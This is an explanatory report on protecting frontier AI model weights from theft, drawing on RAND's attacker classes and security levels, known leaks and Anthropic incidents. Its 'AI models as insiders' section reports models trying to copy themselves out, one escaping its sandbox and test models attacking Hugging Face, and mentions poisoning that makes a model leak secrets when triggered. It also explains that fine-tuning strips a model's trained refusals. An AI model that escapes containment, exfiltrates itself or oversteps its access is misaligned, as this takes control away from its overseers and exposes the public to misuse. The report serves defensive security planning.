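# Protecting AI model weights from theft: security controls, personnel security and coordination among allied governments

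## What model weights are and what a thief gains

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a fixed series of calculations and a very long list of these numbers. Almost everything the model can do depends on their values. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent.

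OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their frontier models (models at least as capable as the best of their time) but keep the weights private. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Guarding a copy of one of these open-weight models is pointless, so a study of weight security by the American research organisation RAND (2024) leaves them out. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this study, which is based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

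### How training produces a file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of a text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and arrives at a probability for every token that might come next. Before training the weights are random, and so the predictions are worthless. Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The software runs a stretch of text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each token that actually followed. Engineers call this measure the loss, L. The software then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and moves it in the direction that lowers the loss:

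new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Later rounds of training replace next-token prediction with other measures, such as people's ratings of the answers or whether code passes its tests, but they also make small changes to the same weights.

Engineers normally fix the number of weights before training starts, and training then sets their values. A longer or more expensive training run therefore improves the values without adding more weights, which is why a very large expense produces a fairly small set of files. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing) and is rumoured to have used more than ten terabytes of training data.

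The size of the files is a matter of multiplication: the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. Leading companies rarely publish the first figure, so take an illustrative model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

2,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with two trillion weights takes up four terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Engineers can shrink it to one terabyte by rounding the weights more coarsely, to half a byte each. This technique, called quantisation, somewhat reduces the model's quality, but a thief might settle for the rounded version.

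### Where the copies are

During training, the weights sit in the memory of a cluster of thousands of chips, which periodically saves a snapshot to storage so that a hardware failure does not waste the run. The developer then copies the finished model to the servers that answer users and keeps backups. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest grade of protection, said in the talk *Security* that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes held weights too, though she expected companies to reduce this. Many of the servers belong to other companies. Anthropic's Claude models run in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company has to guard against those partners' staff as well as its own.

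A developer cannot keep the weights locked away in storage, because the chips must read them whenever the model is used. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chips go through the weights again (or through the relevant part of them, in designs that activate only some weights for any given token), so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes. Fetching the weights from a distant archive each time would be far too slow, so they stay in the chips' working memory while the service is running. If one chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the two-terabyte model above needs at least ten chips for a single running copy, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once. RAND lists this need for constant online availability among the reasons a commercial model is hard to isolate.

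A company may still use a model that it has not released. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic uses an unreleased system "heavily" inside the company for coding, autonomous agent work and generating data. Its weights have to be loaded on running machines, like those of any model in use, and anyone who stole them would have a model that no customer can buy.

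Weights are easier to protect because people can use a model without copying it. The chips must read every weight, but customers need only the answers, and most employees need only to send the model inputs and study the outputs. RAND concludes that companies can put the weights behind interfaces that let people use them without reading out the whole file, which is one of its two reasons for concentrating on weights. Weights are also bulky, and few people have a good reason to copy them. A model's architecture, the plan of its layers and how they connect, is far harder to keep secret because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

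### What a stolen copy gives its holder

RAND's other reason is that the weights are valuable. To produce them independently, a rival would need the data, the training compute and the accumulated know-how of the people who ran the training. Someone who steals the files needs none of these. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, estimated the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and thought the true figure was much higher with talent and infrastructure included.

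A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture, computing power for inference, and people who know how to run a large model, which is a much more common skill than training one. RAND thought the architecture might be inferred from the structure of the weights, since the shapes of the tables reveal a good deal about how the layers fit together. Nevo was a little more cautious and said that one cannot always infer all of it.

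RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Newer models may cost more. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 set a price of $50 per million output tokens, or five cents per thousand. That is what customers pay, and a thief with badly tuned servers could well spend more to run the model than Anthropic does. Still, at that price, ten million tokens, or about seven million words, would cost $500. Nevo called the expense negligible, which seems right for a group that wants one running copy to look for software flaws. It is less obviously right for a country that wants to serve a whole economy with the stolen model, because the cost grows with use and the country would have to obtain enough chips.

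A thief who copies the weights mostly does not get the developer's safeguards, some of which were never part of the model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which it restricts to selected security organisations. The difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and pass those on hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes this layer as something Anthropic applies at inference time, distinct from the weights. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. A thief running the copied weights would not install the classifiers, log conversations or close suspicious accounts.

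Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. But a thief can remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on a small set of examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and both Nevo and Thiergart treat it as settled that it works. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic's safety policy calls for both barriers to misuse and protection of the weights against theft. It makes sense to require both, since barriers on the company's own servers have no effect on a copy running elsewhere.

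A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it also cannot recall stolen weights. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had taken them, Anthropic could not have cut off their access, and anyone they gave a copy to could have made more. A developer may not even notice such a theft, because it still has its own copy of the weights.

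### The harms at issue

The most straightforward harm is commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion when it filed to go public. Much of that value presumably rests on Anthropic being the only company able to sell what its models do. A thief who published the weights would end that exclusivity immediately, while a rival who used them secretly would do slower damage that would be harder to prove.

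Nevo worries most about misuse, especially help with biological weapons. Criminals and states already use hosted models for harm. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges existing models capable enough to be useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes operations with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, including cyberattacks, state surveillance and work on weapons software. Anthropic could detect these operations and shut them down because they ran on servers it controlled. The underlying report, by Anthropic (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which rank below the Mythos class. A stolen Mythos-class model would give such groups more capability without anyone monitoring how they used it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI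 and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that security reviews described by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026 warn of catastrophic misuse if someone steals the leading companies' best models.

A country could also lose its lead in AI through theft. Nevo thinks a stolen model might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, while granting that models age fast and that this matters for competition between countries. A model that helps its developer write code and generate data, the internal use Axios describes, could also help a thief build the next model, though not as much as if the thief had the developer's know-how too. Aging reduces the risk of misuse much less, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

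Theft is a failure of confidentiality, which security specialists distinguish from integrity and availability. An attack on integrity tampers with the model, for instance by altering the weights or the training data so that it behaves badly in conditions the attacker has chosen. An attack on availability, such as wiping the files or disabling the data centre, stops the owner from using the model. Thiergart argues that sabotage of either sort is the main reason to keep investing in security even if China catches up, because evenly matched rivals gain less from stealing each other's models and more from wrecking them. That may well be right, and some of the defences against theft would also help against sabotage. RAND limits its study to confidentiality, and the rest of this report likewise deals with theft.

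### Two early leaks

The first two publicly known cases of frontier or near-frontier weights getting out were rather mild. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models that approved researchers would be allowed to download. *Runaway LLaMA* gives their sizes as 7 to 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). At two bytes each, the largest model's parameters took up about 130 gigabytes. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to prevent this. In their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they observed that a developer can update and control a centralised model, while a released one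 will always be available to bad actors. Nevo counts the weakness of trained-in refusals among the lessons of the leak, but LLaMA is an awkward example because the senators complained that Meta had given it hardly any refusals.

The other case involved the French company Mistral. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users soon noticed that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not ask for its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the poster might consider giving credit. When VentureBeat reported the story, the files were still up and someone had already produced an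 unquantised version.

Nevo regards neither leak as a major security event. Meta had been giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to make it open anyway, and Mistral says it had shared its model quite freely. As far as anyone has established, neither leak involved hacking, and in both cases someone who already had the files put them online.

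## Who might steal weights, and by what routes

The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model already had the files. A thief who wants the weights of a closed frontier model must first gain access to them, and how hard that is depends heavily on who the thief is. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, listed 38 attack vectors (ways to reach the weights or get closer to them) and estimated how feasible each vector is for each class.

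### Interviews, precedents and scores

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers. The remaining two specialised in insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access. The researchers also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news stories.

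For each suggested vector, they looked for a case of its successful use against a real system. They listed a vector if they found such a case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The listings for a few advanced methods used by states rest on this last kind of testimony, which readers have to take on trust.

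The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so each final score is a rounded estimate of the central opinion, not a true average. The researchers disregarded claims that the record plainly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something that such attackers had already done.

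Each score describes a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class against an average technology company with only commonplace protections. If the vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the score assumes that the company has that defence. Success means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, so a score of 2 does not mean a 40 percent chance of losing them.

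Repetition matters too. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Most thefts would take several steps, all of which must succeed. If a theft takes three steps and each works half the time, the whole attempt succeeds only one time in eight.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, uses the same definitions.

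| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
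| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

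The classes describe operations, so one organisation can run operations in several classes. A capable hacking group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation at most, even if it could run a more advanced one against a single target. The leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Whether an AI company faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on which states are capable of one and how badly they want its models.

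OC3 differs from the other categories in that it includes two very different attackers, a criminal gang and a single resentful researcher. The researcher may have no money and know little about hacking, but can already open systems that the gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about the same investment, but it grants that the measures only partly overlap, so a company could easily be well protected against the gang and still be vulnerable to the researcher.

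Motive is not part of the definitions, but it affects what happens after a theft. A gang would presumably want to sell the weights or demand a ransom, which would tend to reveal the theft, while a foreign intelligence agency would have good reason to keep it secret. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo also worries about terrorist organisations and anarchist hacking groups, which might want the model simply to cause damage.

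A company's own government might also steal its weights. RAND's estimates mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign state that has to work in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of hacking or physical operations within their own borders.

### Nine categories of attack

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, four of which are hacking in the ordinary sense. One is running unauthorised code, which means making a machine carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a flaw in its software. Even an old flaw can be enough. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Flaws that the maker does not know about, called zero-days, are harder to defend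 against and therefore expensive. RAND found market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC1 attacker cannot afford one, and the cheapest would take an OC2 attacker's whole budget.

Attackers often find it easier to log in as somebody else using compromised credentials, which include stolen passwords, keys and login sessions. For example, Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung through methods that included deceiving employees and hijacking phone numbers.

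A more ambitious attacker can undermine the access control system itself, so that it accepts forged credentials. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They made false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

Attackers may also be able to bypass security controls entirely if a developer exposes data by mistake. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, through an access token with overly broad permissions. The data included backups of employees' computers that contained passwords and keys. For AI developers, the obvious danger of this kind is a forgotten copy of the weights, such as an old training snapshot or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete.

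Attacks specific to AI form a separate category, partly because the software for training and running models is new and developers wrote much of it in a hurry. Flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, let attackers compromise models, read sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Attackers might also work out a model's weights from its answers, since every answer carries a little information about them. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one table of weights, the one that turns tokens into lists of numbers, from several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. The category also includes distillation, which copies a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs.

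The category "nontrivial access" covers ways into data or networks that their owners believe nobody can reach. The classic protection is an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside, but people still carry files across it. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware over 15 years that crossed air gaps on USB devices, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Air gaps can also fail without an attacker. One expert said that classified air-gapped networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

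Computers also leak information through their power use, sound and radio emissions. Many experts think these side channels are too slow to carry a whole model. But a typical encryption key is 32 bytes, about 60 billion times smaller than a two-terabyte model, and a thief who has the key may be able to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

Attackers can gain physical access by means ranging from low-tech deception to military force. Thieves posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

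A supply-chain attack reaches its target through someone the target trusts. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds sold software for managing corporate networks. The attackers probably got into its network through a reseller of Microsoft products. They then tampered with the system that turns source code into a finished product, so customers received an altered version even though the code the programmers saw was clean.

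After months of testing on SolarWinds' own servers, the attackers let the altered version go out as a routine update, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. They picked more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and ran each intrusion by hand. Nevo says they had about 14 months before anyone noticed. The example is unsettling because installing updates promptly is normally good security practice.

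The remaining category is human intelligence: bribery, extortion, persuasion, and training people to get hired. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied for it from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND points out that a recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state. The recruiter may instead pose as someone who shares an employee's view that AI is moving too fast or that the company should be more open. Hiding the state's role makes recruitment more likely to succeed and less risky for the state. Prosecutors have since brought cases against employees of AI developers, which are better discussed with the measures for vetting staff.

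The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 were most concerned about espionage through human sources, but they were thinking of research know-how, which an engineer can give away in conversation. Nobody can memorize two terabytes of weights, so someone recruited to steal a model would still have to move the files or help others reach them.

### Routes that only states have

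RAND scores eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The study's descriptions of individual vectors show roughly where that boundary lies.

| Route | Who can use it, by RAND's account | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing (deceptive messages that ask for logins) | Anyone, OC1 included | Amateurs can send them on an enormous scale; a service that defeats some two-step logins costs $400 a month |
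| Guessing weak passwords | Anyone, where the company enforces no password policy | Software does the work, for a few dollars per attack at most |
| Opening tamper-resistant hardware | Probably only large organisations that carry out many physical attacks | Needs specialised tools and possession of the device |
| Holding a large stock of zero-days | Capable states | Needs legal powers over researchers, or spies among them |
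| Planting weaknesses in widely used products or standards | A few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies | Needs influence over standards or infrastructure |
| Breaking foundational encryption | A few capable states | Very costly to achieve, far cheaper to reuse |
| Seizing a data centre by force | States and exceptionally large criminal organisations | Militarily easy, but likely to provoke retaliation |

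An attacker's stock of zero-days probably deserves the most attention, because it weakens many other defences. Nevo recommends defence in depth, which means layering protections so that an intruder has to beat all of them. If three layers each fail one time in five, and fail independently, all three fail together only one time in 125. That calculation no longer holds if the attacker already has an unknown flaw for each layer. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days can get past monitoring software and modest layering that would stop an attacker with two.

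States can use the law to build a stock of unfixed flaws. China requires people who find flaws to tell the state before they tell the product's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know of most flaws reported from China before a fix exists. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

The lower rows of the table should also worry companies, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees and attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for OC1. Those ratings again concern know-how, but the first three are also standard ways into the networks where weights are kept, and they succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake.

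### How far to trust the estimates

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. Their answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, spies and unusual ways into networks, with side channels and large stocks of zero-days among the most disputed. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. The estimates are therefore least certain for OC4 and OC5, where an error would do the most harm.

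RAND thinks its numbers may well be too low. Only some attacks become public, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never had. States have also kept attack methods secret for years. Academic cryptographers published a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it then. Anyone who estimated the feasibility of that attack in 1980 from the published literature would have been badly wrong.

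Estimates based on cost can also overstate how hard an attack would be for a state. If a flaw would cost $500,000 to buy, a state that already holds it can use it again for much less, though each use risks exposing it.

Some scores may also be too high, because they assume an average technology company and the leading AI developers presumably have better security. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so a given score may reflect the views of a few people. The classes are useful for sorting threats and deciding what to defend against first, but the individual scores are not very reliable.

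The estimates also date from 2024, and AI has since become far better at hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a flaw and having a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. It also says that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, definitions based on the number of people and months involved understate what a small group can do. An OC2 attacker with a strong model might manage work that once took an OC3 team. The change probably matters less for routes that depend on soldiers, legal powers or a spy already in place.

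### The record at AI companies

Public evidence about attacks on frontier developers is thin. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. The essay does not explain how the hacker got in, and nothing in it suggests that the hacker reached any weights. Internal messages could still help someone steal weights, because they may well contain passwords. In a survey that RAND cites, 62 per cent of employees said they shared passwords by text message or email.

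In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web reports that they took no weights, reached no customer data and did not breach Anthropic's core networks. They could use the model but had no way to copy it. Gaining this access does not appear to have required methods that only states have.

Anthropic's reliance on outside vendors for vetting is more worrying than the incident itself. Those vendors vetted about 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them. RAND had described getting an agent hired as a slow and costly method used by capable states, but at a labelling vendor it might have taken little more than a job application. The job would have given access to the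 models' answers but not to their weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident that may be the same one. It says an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to a third-party contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day of the model's limited release. The essay also lists two mistakes from March 2026 that involved no break-in. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool.

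The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks, states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of closed frontier weights as of December 2025. The contractors who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 took no weights.

The lack of a known theft of a leading model is fair evidence that no criminal gang has managed one, because a gang would probably have demanded a ransom, sold the model or posted a public download link by now. It is much weaker evidence about states, whose thefts may go undetected. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for over a year while taking documents from some of the best-defended networks in the world.

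### AI models as insiders

Developers now also have to consider the threat from their own models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model in use inside a company could act as an insider, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Some internal models have no safeguards, and researchers deliberately train others to misbehave to study the result. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site on which Mistral's leaked model had appeared. The Next Web mentions that Anthropic's most capable system at one point escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and emailed a researcher. Even a model with no aims of its own can be a risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to employees who aren't allowed to see it, and that an attacker could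 tamper with training data so that a model sends out secrets when triggered. RAND describes an insider as having plenty of access but modest skills and resources, a description that fits an AI model badly. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, and a company may run many copies of a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

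## The five security levels, and where AI companies stand

RAND pairs its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at SL3, for example, if it would probably stop an OC3 operation. Because this definition leaves open how to reach a level, RAND also wrote a benchmark for each one, listing the measures it estimates are the minimum needed. Each list includes everything on the lists for lower levels.

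The researchers built the lists from the feasibility scores. They counted an attack vector as feasible for a class of attacker if it scored above 1, and they placed the defences against it at the security level for the least capable class that could use it. For example, amateurs can guess weak passwords, so password rules belong to SL1. The researchers then revised the lists over several rounds with experts, because measures affect one another and a sound defence needs some redundancy. Errors in the scores can carry over into the lists, and the scores are least certain for OC4 and OC5.

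### SL1 and SL2

SL1 should stop amateurs and more experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately. The company keeps its weights internal, encrypts them where it can, and restricts and logs access to them. Employees need more than a password to log in, and new ones get basic security training. Modern cloud services include much of this. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy established security products, because tools they write themselves are more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

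At SL2 a company should also withstand a professional hacker working alone, or a skilled group making only a moderate effort. The most important addition is control over copies of the weights, which may be stored only on servers, never on employees' own devices. The company also monitors copies across its whole network. Thiergart said researchers sometimes kept weights on laptops, and a company where this happens is below SL2 however good its other defences are. SL2 also requires that encryption keys are kept in a dedicated key management system, people who work with the weights log in with physical security keys, and guards control who enters the data centre. Most of the rest is standard good practice, and RAND thinks the main danger is overlooking a weakness.

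RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet the whole benchmark and still have its model stolen by one disgruntled employee with access.

### SL3

SL3 should stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. The company now has to assume that an attacker already has some access or ability the company didn't expect, perhaps because the attacker works there or has bought a zero-day. RAND's main advice is to shrink the attack surface, the set of places an attacker could target.

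The company moves the weights to central storage on machines that do nothing else. Authorised employees can use the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. The interface's code should be simple and contain as little outside software as possible, since every extra component might have a flaw. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also plants honeypots, decoys that no honest employee has any reason to touch, so that anyone who opens one gives themselves away.

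OC3 includes both the gang and the resentful researcher, so the benchmark combines the measures against each. Someone who steals an employee's login can use that employee's access, so many restrictions on insiders also work against outside attackers.

### SL4

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. At the most critical points, the company enforces its limits with specialised hardware rather than trusting software or general-purpose hardware. Examples include a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, and confidential computing, which protects the weights even while chips are processing them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

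The benchmark also bars everyone from bringing devices near the machines that hold the weights. It requires a security team that can find zero-days itself, has experience with state attackers, and has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. The company must also vet its investors, since an investor might have influence that a foreign state could use. RAND expects these requirements to reduce productivity and convenience much more than those of the lower levels do.

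### SL5

RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4 describe a system that "can likely" stop the attacker. Its SL5 definition is weaker, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The company stores the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. It supervises everyone who enters the room where they are stored, and even people with approved access cannot carry out a large amount of data. It formally verifies critical hardware, which means proving mathematically that the design does what it should. It keeps no backup way to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could use it too. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if customers lose service.

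The unsolved problem is protecting a model in commercial use, when it has to answer requests from the internet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing a new device, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that banks use for encryption keys but with an interface for running AI models. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

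Several kinds of measure run through the benchmarks and become stricter with each level.

| Level | Testing | Software suppliers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Internal reviews | Check a program's reputation before using it | No number given |
| SL2 | Mandatory outside reviews; a bug-bounty programme | Review suppliers' own security | No number given |
| SL3 | A well-funded elite outside team with access to designs and code | Keep an inventory of all software; suppliers about as secure as the company | 2 |
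| SL4 | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights | Only approved programs, built to a recognised supply-chain standard | 4 |
| SL5 | An active search for zero-days and other crucial flaws | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source | 8 |

The number of layers doubles with each level above SL3. RAND recommends so many because a state with a large stock of zero-days may have one for each of several layers.

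### Expert estimates without a test

RAND did not test the benchmarks by building a system to meet each level's list and having attackers of the matching capability try to breach it. It says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects them to need correction.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed slightly over how much SL3 should require. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. The most extreme views were that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts also insisted that a company cannot secure a model unless it cuts the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

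The experts agreed more easily on what belonged in a benchmark than on which measures contributed most to security, so partial compliance is hard to interpret. A company that has implemented nine-tenths of the SL3 measures may have nearly all of the protection, or it may have left out the most important measure. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, since a single forgotten copy of the weights can leave them open to theft despite an otherwise thorough defence.

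A single rating also covers several settings. RAND considered five in which a company must protect its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. The same model may be in several of these settings at once, and a thief needs a copy from only one, so a company's security level for that model can be no higher than that of its weakest setting.

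### A standard for the highest level

RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but says companies that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies this idea to the top level. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, developed the standard over several months with frontier AI companies, government partners and security experts. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and was updated on 4 June.

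The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce. A company can change a password policy quickly, but may need years to replace a data centre with the wrong walls or chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and argues that they need to start now to keep that option open.

The document contains 43 controls, or individual security requirements, grouped into 10 families of related controls. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds to that catalogue or changes in it. Organisations with high security needs commonly use the catalogue already, so they can easily see what is new. Besides these 43 controls, companies would need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines to meet SL5. The task force also plans to map SL5 against the US Defense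 Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The architecture has five parts: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security. Later sections describe the main rules in each. Some rules approximate how governments protect their own secrets, and the task force notes where a private company may need state help. Its unsettled questions include personnel vetting and intruder detection. That seems appropriate for a version 0.1, but it leaves companies planning from a draft, with no agreed test to pass.

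### What companies promise

Most leading developers have published policies that link their precautions to what their models can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found provisions on weight security in 11 of them.

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has changed it considerably since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which do not correspond exactly to RAND's levels. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard to a deployed model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

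The security controls Anthropic announced for ASL-3 in October 2024 closely resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark. Under Anthropic's plan, nobody would keep permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm it with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the resulting permission would be temporary and limited. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. The plan also included honeypots containing fake weights.

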